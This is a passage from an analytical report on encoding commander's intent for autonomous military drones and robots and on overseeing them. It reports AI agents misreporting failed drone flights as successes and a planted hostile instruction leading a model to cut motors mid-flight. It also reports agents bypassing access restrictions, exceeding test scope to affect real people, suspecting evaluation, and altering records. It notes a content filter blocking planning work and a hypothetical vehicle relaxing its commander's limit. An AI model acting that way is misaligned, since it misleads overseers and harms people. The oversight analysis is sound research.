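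At that point the drone needs instructions from a person again, so it flies back towards the place where it lost the link, and then on towards its operator, until the link returns and it can report. The operator then gives it the same tasks or new ones. The drone never has to fire a weapon itself, but the artillery will probably fire once it has the coordinates.

The commander knows in advance roughly where such a drone will go and what it will look for. But its mission plan, though it has a good fallback, contains very little of the commander's intent, because the key tasks name places and objects rather than results. If the enemy guns have moved to a wood outside the marked areas, the drone searches the empty areas and returns. If another drone has already found the guns, it keeps looking for them. *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (2026) includes this last problem, in which an objective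 becomes redundant once another robot has met it, in its survey of uncertain mission specifications.

Corbett accepts that some key tasks do not translate easily. He also found that no single military system had all the abilities his scheme needs. Target recognition and navigation without GPS both existed, but he knew of no research that had combined them.

### Orders written in a formal language

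Computer scientists were trying to write intent for machines well before the war in Ukraine. Hieb and Schade (2007) worked on Battle Management Language, a proposed open standard for military orders and reports. They wanted orders that a computer could process without ambiguity but that still conveyed a commander's goals and concept of operations. At the time, there was no established method for modelling intent.

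Their approach was to give orders a grammar, with fixed slots for what to do, who orders it, who does it, where, when and why. In a simplified version of such a grammar, the battalion's task at the river might look like this:

```
Verb:      seize
Tasker:    Brigade
Taskee:    Battalion_1
Affected:  Bridge_A
Where:     at Crossing_A
When:      end no later than 0400
Why:       in order to enable Task_7
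Label:     Task_3
```

Task_7 is the armour's crossing. A computer can check that some unit has been ordered to carry out Task_7, and that no other unit needs the same bridge at the same hour. If the brigade cancels the crossing, the computer can infer that Task_3 no longer has a purpose, an inference Corbett's drone could not make.

But the order gives the reason only as a reference to another task, and nothing in it indicates that a ford would also enable Task_7. The verb also leaves out the steps needed to carry out the task. A battalion staff knows how to seize a bridge, but a machine that cannot plan would need separate instructions for every vehicle.

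In his thesis, *Modelling, Formalising, and Implementing Intent in Command and Control Systems*, Per Gustavsson tried to model intent because existing data formats could not represent it in a way machines could interpret, and because people defined the word differently. In *An Operational Decision Support Model using BML* (Gustavsson, 2009), an order describes actions, the actions cause effects, and the effects produce the end state. *Operations Intent and Effects Model* (Moore, Gustavsson and colleagues, 2011) addresses missions that combine armies with aid organisations and companies from several countries. These partners share few habits or assumptions, so the order has to include more of what an officer would normally leave out.

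With this chain, a computer at the river could look for another action that has the same effect as taking the bridge. It would find the ford only if somebody had entered it in the data, along with the depth of the water and the firmness of the riverbed. A formal language therefore contains only the part of the purpose that its author writes down, and the author has to write it in an unfamiliar notation while preparing for a battle.

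### Reading an intent written in sentences

Commanders write in ordinary sentences, so later researchers tried to extract the structure of their intent automatically. *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (2022) reduced commander's intent to a set of goals and constraints and trained a model to infer them from everyday language.

Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025), in *How a machine can understand the command intent*, built a tool that reads a freely written intent and shows the commander a picture of how it has interpreted his words, as a subordinate does in a backbrief. It then turns the intent into a measure of effectiveness, a number that a planning program can use to compare courses of action in a simulated battle. Platoon commanders from the Dutch 11th Airmobile Brigade were pleasantly surprised by how much the tool understood, and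 they liked the feedback. Their reaction is encouraging, but a good backbrief doesn't prove understanding, whether it comes from an officer or a machine. The number is also risky, because a program that searches for the highest score will give no weight to anything the score leaves out.

The tasks an order implies are harder to identify than the ones it states. According to *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), text analysis can extract the higher commander's intent and the specified tasks because the order contains them, but a commander identifies the inferred tasks by his own judgment. Mistakes here lead to flawed courses of action, so the design requires more precision at this stage than at any other.

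*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models do this work. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents of the kind a military staff receives. Twenty models read the documents and wrote briefs setting out the mission, tasks, limits, assumptions and risks. Another model graded the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements.

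The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Under a weighted scoring system, a brief could earn up to nine points for an essential conclusion and lose up to nine for a harmful one. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 0.574 on that scale, where a perfect brief earns 1. Across the models, briefs included 58 per cent of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33 per cent of those a planner had to infer. Omissions made up six in ten of the failures.

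In one crisis, the United States has to protect Cuban civilians while a separate plan for regime change waits for a political decision. A good brief has to point out the tension between the two and keep them separate. A planner that merged them would repeat Halsey's mistake of treating a conditional task as one already in force. A brief by Claude Opus 5 for the same crisis listed the regime's weaknesses and called for releasing evidence of its killings, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime.

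The models did best on constraints, meeting 72 per cent of the requirements, and met 66 per cent on the higher mission and intent. They did worst, at 31 per cent, at identifying what information the commander would need for later decisions. More time to reason made no consistent difference. The content filter of one model, Claude Fable 5.1, cut off every brief it wrote on one crisis and four out of five on another, so an army could hardly rely on it to finish an order.

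No human staff wrote briefs for comparison, so 62 per cent may be better or worse than a tired brigade staff would manage. The four planners who checked the grading agreed only moderately (0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Still, the gap between stated and inferred points appeared in every model, and a subordinate relies on inference when his plan has failed.

*WARBENCH* (2026) grades plans written by language models against legal limits. Three experts in military law broke legal principles down into checklists, which another language model uses to assess the plans, and any lawful plan can pass. A reviewer could test a machine's plan against the brigade commander's own limits in the same way.

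### Models that direct machines

A written brief still has to be turned into commands that a vehicle can carry out. Researchers have connected language models to drones in several ways, which differ mainly in how much they leave to the model.

*Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) describes a system that leaves a lot to the model. Users state an objective in ordinary language, and the model runs a swarm of drones through a set of defined software tools. The hope is for a future in which "saying the mission is enough to make the swarm move". Tests of six models on four missions found that the tools were essential for reliable long flights, and that smaller models struggled to sustain long missions without extra help.

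Majeed and Majid (2026) give the model less freedom in *CommandSwarm*. The model turns a spoken or written command into a behaviour tree, a branching plan of conditions and actions that lets a robot try another branch when one fails. A separate program then checks the tree against a list of permitted actions and rejects anything else. Majeed and Majid tested eleven small open models and concluded that this check and a safety filter are still necessary even when the plans look good.

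In *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026), a small language model only converts speech into a structured order. Conventional algorithms, which give the same answer every time, do all the planning. This design avoids invented commands and slow replies from a distant data centre. But such a model cannot use the commander's purpose even if the commander states it, so the drones again follow a task list.

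*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, with 1,010 simulated flights. Eleven models flew drones by calling functions such as "take off" through a server that checked every command. Most did well on routine missions, and with one common autopilot, eight of the eleven passed at least 90 per cent of their flights.

The models were bad at keeping time. When asked to hover for about ten seconds, they came within two seconds of the target in only 26 of 110 trials. When the researchers counted this hold as part of the mission, the number of successful models fell from eight to one. The bridge order contains many times, so ordinary software would have to handle the timing.

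The models also reported 62 of 124 failed flights as successes. In 28 of those cases, the server had sent a message that was wrong or easy to misread, such as "success" when the drone had accepted a command but not yet moved. In the other 34, the model made the false claim without such a message. A brigade relying on such a report might send its tanks to a place with no crossing.

Limits worked when the model could not change them. In 110 trials that tried to send a drone out of its permitted zone, the models refused 48 times and the server blocked the other 62 attempts, so no drone left the zone. A safeguard that relied on the model to confirm dangerous commands failed. The server required the model to return a code before such a command, but a model following a hostile instruction planted in its input returned the code and cut the motors in flight.

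Ramos Silva and Burke also tested a lost connection. A simple script with no language model started a flight of nearly 38 minutes, then lost contact for four minutes. The flight finished because the server held the whole plan. When a language model supervised long missions, only three of nine succeeded. But the server and the models were both on the ground, so enemy jamming of the aircraft would have cut it off from both.

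### Encoding the bridge order

Suppose a group of ground robots and small drones replaces the leading battalion at the river. The brigade's staff might convert its order into this list:

```
TASKS      1  Reach the near bank and inspect Bridge A by 0330
           2  Hold both ends of Bridge A by 0400
           3  Measure whether Bridge A will carry a tank
           4  Hold the high ground over the crossing
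              until all the armour is across

LIMITS     A  Do not cross the ridge line without
              a coded release from brigade
           B  No artillery or mortar fire inside
              the town boundary

VALID IF   Tasks 2 and 3: Bridge A is standing
           All tasks: brigade has not cancelled the crossing
           Latest useful opening = arrival of reserve - 3 hours
              (0900 - 3 hours = 0600)

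REPORT     Bridge not held by 0400; bridge too weak for tanks;
           enemy reserve seen

LINK LOST  Continue the current task while it is valid
           If it is not valid: stop on the near bank and
              send a drone back to report
```

In the instructions for an autonomous unit, the ridge becomes a line of coordinates and the town becomes a closed shape, so someone has to decide whether that shape includes a farm just outside the last street.

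The validity conditions serve the same purpose as the German test for a fundamental change. A machine can check the listed conditions very quickly, but a captain might also notice one that nobody had listed, such as a river that has risen a metre overnight.

This list includes the reason for the crossing only as a calculation of the deadline. If the drones detect the enemy reserve approaching and estimate that it will arrive at 0800, the deadline moves to 0500 without a new order. But the drones cannot work out that any other crossing would serve the same purpose.

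### When the bridge is gone

At 0330 the robots find the bridge destroyed and the radio link dead. Tasks 2 and 3 are no longer valid, and no task mentions a ford, so the robots stop on the near bank and send a drone back. They have followed their instructions correctly and are now waiting by the bridge, like the captain who dug in there.

This may do no harm. If the robots are as fast as the battalion, they can leave for the ford as late as 0430. If a drone can fly clear of the jamming and return with an answer by then, which the runner could not do, the brigade commander has time to send them there himself. A machine with limited judgment is good enough when a fast messenger can bring it a human decision in time. But if the enemy shoots the drone down, the robots wait past 0430 and the crossing opens too late for part of the armour.

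The staff could easily add a branch to the behaviour tree that sends the unit to the ford if the bridge is down. But the ford may be flooded, and then the tree needs another branch. Winner and colleagues found the same weakness in written intents that list preferred actions.

Suppose the staff instead gives the machines the goal of opening a crossing that will carry tanks by 0600, within limits A and B. A planning program can search the map for anything that meets the goal. Like the good captain, it rejects a footbridge as too weak, finds the ford, and sends a robot to measure the depth and test the bed.

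If the group includes armoured bulldozers, the program could also knock down a row of houses by the river and push the rubble in to make a causeway. This plan uses no artillery or mortars and stays well short of the ridge, so it breaks neither limit. The program would choose it if the ford were missing from its map, or if the causeway would get the group across ten minutes sooner.

The brigade commander would be appalled, because his end state required that people could still live in the town. The staff left this out of the goal because it is hard to measure. If they put it back as "at least 90 per cent of houses standing", the program may use the other 10 per cent as building material. They could ban demolition, but then they would have to anticipate the next harmful method. A battalion commander would not need the ban, because he would know without being told that bulldozing the houses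 would defeat his superior's purpose in protecting them from mortars.

A language model might recognize this too, since its training data includes a great deal about war and towns. MA-Bench gives some reason to doubt it, because the models made the harmful moves that graders were watching for in more than a quarter of the cases where they could. But those cases were staff briefs, and a model might do better with one concrete question about knocking down houses.

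*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) would go further and let a machine relax a limit set by its commander. In its fictional scenario, an unmanned ground vehicle loses contact on a mission with a clear intent: save a life, stay under cover and avoid delay. The alternative routes would add 7 per cent to the journey and exceed the deviation the commander allowed. The vehicle weighs its options against the intent and relaxes the limit. The commander later replies, "Detour approved", and the scenario presents this as mission command between a human and a machine.

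The detour seems sensible, and few commanders would object to a slightly longer journey. But the commander's approval is also part of the invented scenario. The same rule would let the machines at the river drop mortar bombs on the town if they calculated that the crossing depended on it. An encoded order therefore has to separate preferences, which a machine may trade against one another, from limits, which it may not. A cap on detours is a preference in most operations, but the ridge and the ban on shelling the town are limits.

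### What each method keeps

| Method | Purpose | Priority | Unstated background knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preloaded tasks | Lost, except where it has become a task or a time | A fixed order of tasks | Only what the staff foresaw |
| Formal language | Kept as a link to another task or an end state | Kept if someone writes it in | Only facts someone has entered |
| Planner with a goal | Kept as a condition or a score | Kept as weights, which may permit trades the commander would reject | Only facts in its map and simulation |
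| Language model | Kept in words, but the model may miss what follows from it | Main points usually survive better than secondary ones | A great deal, used unreliably |

Encoding priorities for a machine could also help commanders write better orders for people, because they would have to answer questions that a written order can leave open. A programmer given Nimitz's clause about destroying the Japanese fleet would have had to ask how many ships counted as an opportunity, and what should happen at San Bernardino Strait while Halsey's fleet was away. Nimitz's plan did not include an answer to either question.

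Background knowledge is the hardest thing to transfer. Officers have always learned it mainly through shared schooling, rehearsals and arguments over the map, rather than from written orders. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller et al., 2024), written mostly by researchers at the U.S. Army's own laboratory, warns that new technology often replaces the habits that build this understanding, such as repeating an order and putting it in one's own words. The paper still favors planning software that takes objectives and constraints from soldiers. If the software also drafts and distributes the plan, officers may understand the intent less well than before, even though they would have to notice if the machine had misinterpreted it.

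For the river, the most defensible arrangement combines several of these methods. The machines' instructions include the purpose, so they can look for another crossing, but they choose only from permitted actions such as moving, observing, testing the riverbed, holding ground and reporting. Separate software that the planner cannot alter enforces the ridge line and the ban on fire into the town, and tracks the time. This list of actions lets the machines find the ford and prevents them from demolishing the houses. It also rules out useful actions that nobody thought to permit, such as towing a stranded barge into place as a bridge, which a resourceful captain might have tried.

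## Overseeing autonomous units by their stated intent

Suppose the brigade sends machines to the river with a stated purpose, a list of permitted actions, and separate software that enforces the ridge line and the ban on fire into the town. An overseer must still approve the statement and its limits, test how the machines respond to situations nobody planned for, watch for departures from the statement or its limits, halt or recall the machines if something goes wrong, and review the records afterwards. Civilian researchers divide the work similarly. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, lists auditing AI models before deployment, monitoring them in operation and investigating incidents.

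### What each task can catch

The brigade commander should approve the encoded order as well as the prose version he wrote, because his staff can lose part of the purpose when they convert it. He might notice that the task list for the river mentions no crossing except the bridge, or that the outline of the town leaves out an inhabited farm. But he can't tell from reading the encoded order how a planning program will pursue the goal he has approved.

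The commander can test whether the machines would act as he intends. As in Shattuck's training method, he first records what he would want if the bridge were gone, the ford were flooded or the enemy fled over the ridge. His staff then runs the machines through each case in simulation and compares the results with his answers. The test could expose the plan to bulldoze houses into a causeway. The machines don't need a perfect score to compare well with people, since by the strict count Shattuck's company commanders matched their superior's intent in only 34 per cent of episodes.

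The staff can also repeat a simulation thousands of times, but some doubt remains even if no run fails. When n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. After 1,000 runs without a failure, that is 3 in 1,000, so a force flying 300 missions a week could see about one breach a week. The calculation also assumes that the simulations resemble real missions, but simulations include only the surprises that somebody thought of.

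Watching the machines during the operation can catch some of the rest, because many signs of an expansive reading are visible from outside. If the robots leave the high ground above the crossing to chase trucks, they have put a general aim ahead of a specific task, as Halsey did. But one soldier can't watch many machines closely. If he supervises 40 and each needs a decision every 20 minutes, he has 30 seconds for each decision.

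Software can help a commander monitor autonomous units. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which one AI agent monitors another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes as it plans. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), effective monitoring lets an overseer detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Jamming also cuts off a monitor at headquarters when the machines most depend on their commander's intent, so at least part of the monitoring has to travel with them.

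A halt can stop harm that has already begun, if the signal gets through. The staff has to decide beforehand what a halted machine does. A robot firing mortars should stop at once, but a robot on the bridge should clear the roadway first, or the tanks will be stuck behind it. Halting can also cause long delays. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest tests of this kind while it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designed them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. An army in the middle of a river crossing can't wait that long, so it needs another way to do the machines' work if it has to stop them.

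Reviewing the records comes too late to save the town, but it can reveal faults that nobody noticed at the time. It can also be a very large job. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company searched about 141,000 records and found three incidents. In August it discovered that the search had missed a set of records, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. An army with thousands of drones would need similar software, and its search could also miss important records.

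### What the American directive requires

The main American rule on these machines is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, of 5 June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, so that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision, so the January 2023 text is probably still in force in December 2026.

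The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within time, area and other constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get more input from its operator before continuing.

Armies ask nearly the opposite of an officer. When his orders no longer fit the situation and he can't reach his superior, he is supposed to use the intent to work out what else to do. Under the directive, a weapon that can't stay within its constraints has to stop or ask. The directive therefore treats intentions mainly as limits, which is sensible for decisions to fire. If the robots' mortar is shelling enemy infantry who then run into the town, nobody wants the robots to reason about whether the brigade's purpose would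 justify following them with fire.

The clause also names two people without ranking them. A brigade commander and the soldier at the console may want different things, so the order should state whose intention prevails. Nesting would normally give priority to the commander's.

The directive is best known for requiring designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. It does not require a person to approve every shot, so a commander might exercise this judgment earlier, by choosing where, when and against what kind of target to release a weapon. To inform that judgment, the directive calls for realistic tests against an adaptive enemy, displays that trained operators readily understand, technology that the relevant people can audit, and clear procedures for switching functions off.

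Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings take it outside the earlier approval. Exceptions include weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks, if an operator supervises them and they engage only equipment. The officials approve a type of weapon, perhaps years before the battle. They can't check whether the brigade's order for tonight names the right crossing, so that remains the commander's job.

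The directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles and aircraft, so it leaves out Corbett's reconnaissance drones, even though artillery would probably fire at the coordinates they report. A drone that mistook a tractor for a gun could contribute to killing the farmer without being a weapon under the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the software chain leading to a strike should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. That approach is better for overseeing intent, because the error would occur in the recognition software and not in the artillery.

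The revision could make the rule stricter or looser. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a U.S. senator concerned about a rapid update, wrote to the secretary of defense to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the update sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse categories such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

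The U.S. Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that international forums had no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system, while some organisations were calling for regulation or a ban. An American commander can look up which machines his own country's directive covers. If an allied battalion joins him with its own machines, he can't assume that its government uses the same categories or requires a weapon to stop and check with a human, so he has to write that requirement into the order.

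### Building intent into the system

In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), Annett and Giordano, two scholars at the U.S. National Defense University, propose a more detailed arrangement called synthesized command, or SYNTHComm. It would give machines more freedom to collect and sort information but would require immediate human approval before a machine designates or engages a target. The proposal is not official policy.

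One proposal divides oversight among three groups. System architects encode the basic logic. Operational commanders set the mission's parameters and ethical boundaries. Field supervisors stay in contact with the machines and can override their recommendations or halt them. Any anomaly in the system's logic, sensors or behaviour must trigger a signal early enough for a person to respond before the anomaly causes harm. A continuous archive records what the system did, how it reached its decisions and what the operators told it.

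At the river, the architects would build the planning program, the brigade commander would specify the deadline, the ridge and the ban on shelling, and a soldier near the bank would supervise. The archive would help a reviewer most, because he could see what the machines' sensors had detected and which options the program had rejected, whereas an officer has to reconstruct his reasons from memory. Dividing the work could leave gaps, as it did at Leyte Gulf, where Kinkaid and Halsey each left the strait to the other. The architects and the commander may each assume that the other will handle the ban on demolition. One person should have the task of looking for such gaps.

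A larger difficulty arises when the supervisor loses contact. In 2025 Annett and Giordano wrote that these systems "cannot yet accurately interpret intent", so they wanted people to be able to intervene at every level. Eight months later, in *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), they proposed embedding the commander's intent and constraints directly in the system, so that oversight would not depend on occasional human intervention. That approach is much better suited to a battlefield where communications are jammed. But if these systems still cannot interpret intent accurately, a machine that has lost contact may act on a misinterpretation of its commander's intent.

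Newer evidence suggests that the doubt was partly right. In the MA-Bench test, language models could often extract what a commander had written but were unreliable at working out what followed from it. However, the models were writing briefs, which a planner at headquarters has time to correct before anyone acts on them.

Building a limit into software is safer than building in a purpose. Software can enforce the ridge line without interpreting why it is there, but it has to interpret the purpose to some extent to recognise that a ford would serve as well as a bridge. The machines at the river should therefore be given both, but be free to interpret the purpose only when choosing among actions that would do little harm if they got it wrong. Going to the ford by mistake wastes an hour, while misreading the purpose of a mortar could kill people.

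### How AI agents treat a purpose and a restriction

Recent incidents with language-model agents offer some evidence about what machines do when a restriction keeps them from their goal. None of these incidents involved a military unit, and the agents were working on computers and websites.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of action that the company had not intended. Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal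 Tests* (2026) reported that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Claude worked around these restrictions when it should have stopped. An officer who is forbidden to pass the ridge and sends his men around the end of it has done much the same. These individual examples don't establish how often this would happen in other work, but they suggest how to write a limit for a machine. The order forbids passing the ridge because the brigade's own artillery is firing on the far side, so the software should keep the machines from entering any of the area under fire by any route.

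A more serious incident led AISI to pause its tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and had deliberately given it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

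In the four earlier incidents Anthropic found in its own records, the agents had worse information. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. A reviewer who judged them as he would an officer would have to start from what they had been told. An officer who shells a village after his superior told him it was an empty training site is less to blame than one who knows people live there.

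That excuse is only partial, because an officer who saw washing on the lines would be expected to cease fire. When Anthropic edited one of the records to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic also reported that the models never deviated from trying to solve their assigned exercise, and in some cases tried to stop the task. So these agents understood their goal well enough but failed to recognise when pursuing it had become unacceptable. A human subordinate who reads a purpose too broadly makes the same mistake.

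Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed Claude to conduct a cyberattack. This is less reassuring for an army, whose machines will often have orders to attack. The tested models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public versions, and an army may want some of those safeguards removed too.

Testing beforehand should help to catch such behaviour, but an agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. AISI looked into this in December 2026. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test. The test was not a military one, the model may not have believed it was being evaluated in all of those runs, and the figure doesn't measure how often the suspicion changed its behaviour.

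Armies learn a lot from exercises even though soldiers usually know when they are in one. A commander who has watched a captain for a year has also seen him on ordinary days, when he isn't performing. An overseer can do something similar by comparing a machine's behaviour in tests with its records from routine patrols. If the machine keeps well clear of a boundary in every test but repeatedly works along the edge of one on patrol, the tests have not measured how it behaves in routine use, which is what the overseer needs to know.

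A machine can mistake a real operation for a test. Engineers will probably train and test military machines largely in simulation, because real battles are rare and dangerous. If a machine behaves more recklessly when it classifies its surroundings as simulated, it may behave that way in a real town after classifying it wrongly. The safest rule is that its limits apply in full whether or not it appears to be in a test.

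### How far a machine resembles a subordinate

Commander's intent works between officers partly because they attended the same schools. A language model is trained on more writing about war than any captain has read, but it has never commanded anything, and the brigade commander took no part in its training. This difference is smaller than it looks, because officers in Shattuck's study who had served longer under the same commander did not appear to understand him better, and a staff can question a machine far more often than it can question a captain.

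However, the staff's tests of a machine may no longer apply after a software update, whereas a captain who gave sensible answers on Monday will probably still give them on Friday. The directive calls for further senior review only after a substantial change, but a small update could still alter how the machine interprets an order. The brigade should repeat its own tests after every update, however minor.

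Accountability is harder to transfer to autonomous units. An officer who departs from an order accepts responsibility for the result, and his superiors can question, relieve or try him. The prospect makes some officers careful and others too timid, as it may have made Bonin at Königgrätz. Nobody can usefully punish a machine, so blame has to fall on people. The U.S. Army already holds a commander responsible for everything his command does or fails to do. For an autonomous unit, a reviewer would ask whether the commander approved a bad order, ignored a failed test or sent the machines on a mission they were not built for.

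Suppose a commander gave a clear order and the machines did well in tests, but they bulldozed houses he meant to spare because of a flaw that only their maker could have found. It would be unfair to treat him as if he had ordered it. But if nobody answers for it, units will want to leave their riskiest decisions to machines. The army should decide beforehand who investigates the maker and who can withdraw the machines from service.

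A superior also depends on honest reports, and machines have a mixed record of providing them. In the simulated drone flights run by Ramos Silva and Burke, language models reported half of the failed missions as successes. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence in its four cybersecurity incidents, but it has also published case studies of agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

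People do this too, as the false reports from Lavelle's command showed. An overseer can't record what goes on in a captain's head, but he can fit a machine with separate instruments that log its position, its camera images and every shot it fires, and keep that log where the planning software can't change it. He can then check the machine's own account against the log. At the river, the brigade should want a depth measurement from the ford as well as a message that the ford is open.

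Human subordinates tend to make different mistakes from one another. Suppose four captains each have a 10 per cent chance of misreading an order, independently of one another. The chance that all four misread it is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If one program with the same error rate directs all four companies and receives the same reports for each, the chance that all four go wrong together is about 1 in 10. The number of companies in error averages 0.4 in both cases, but when the program is wrong, there may be nobody left to notice the mistake or hold the crossing.

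Real captains are less independent than this because they share a school and a commander, and identical programs will act differently if their sensors show them different things. The risk is still much greater with machines, and it may grow if armies buy them in bulk. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the United States plans to bring its scattered drone efforts under one headquarters, with an initial capability by 1 October 2027. This could allow a common standard for testing, but it could also spread the same flaw across the whole force.

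Copies do have an advantage over human officers, because once engineers have corrected a fault, they can correct it in every machine. But one copy is a poor check on another, because a monitor that runs the same model as the unit it is watching may accept the unit's bad reasoning. Anthropic's search of its records, in which Claude reviewed the work of Claude models, carries some of the same risk. An army should use a monitor from a different maker and have people check a sample of what it approves.

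Machines also act faster than their overseers. Infantry walking at 4 km an hour would take 45 minutes to cover the 3 km from the bridge to the ridge, long enough for someone to notice and call them back. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would take two and a half minutes. Annett and Giordano accept that human approval causes delay, but argue that the delay allows more accurate judgment. That is true if the supervisor has time to look at the evidence, but a supervisor with 40 machines and half a minute for each will mostly approve requests without checking it.

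The speed of autonomous units is a reason to decide in advance which of their actions must wait for a person's approval. A machine can test the riverbed or turn back from the ridge on its own, and a fast response there only helps. It would not have waited more than five hours to march, as Bonin did. For an attack near the town, the order should require the machine to wait for approval, and the commander should receive few enough of these requests to consider each one properly.

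### Whose intent a supplier's model carries

An army usually buys its language models from a company that has already trained them to favour some actions and refuse others. The brigade commander may never have seen the company's instructions. When Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off its briefs in the MA-Bench test, the planners ran into a limit they had not set. If a machine stopped like this at the river, the brigade would have no crossing, and its commander would not know why.

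According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth called in January 2026 for suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then took coercive action against the company.

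The courts have since divided.

An army can't have a company decide in the middle of a battle which lawful orders its machines will carry out. That would put an unelected outsider in the chain of command, without the commander's information or responsibility. But the company may know better than the army what its model can't do reliably. If it refuses to let the model choose targets because the model makes too many mistakes, the refusal is a warning about the equipment, and a contract that overrides it won't make the model more accurate.

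The June memorandum deals mainly with control after delivery. According to LexBlog's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), contracts must ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* adds that, as far as the law permits, agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

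These clauses keep the supplier from switching off a drone in flight. They don't remove whatever the supplier's training has already put into the model, and they could delay repairs. If Anthropic or any other maker discovered that its model misread boundaries, it could no longer correct the army's copies by itself. The army would need its own people to test the correction and install it quickly.

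A supplier should therefore have to disclose, before delivery, every kind of order its model will refuse and every task for which it considers the model unfit. The commander can then consider these restrictions alongside his own limits and plan around them. If the machines at the river won't direct mortar fire, he can leave the mortars to soldiers. If they stop for an undisclosed reason, the reviewer should judge the commander by the restrictions he knew about and ask the supplier to explain why the machines stopped.
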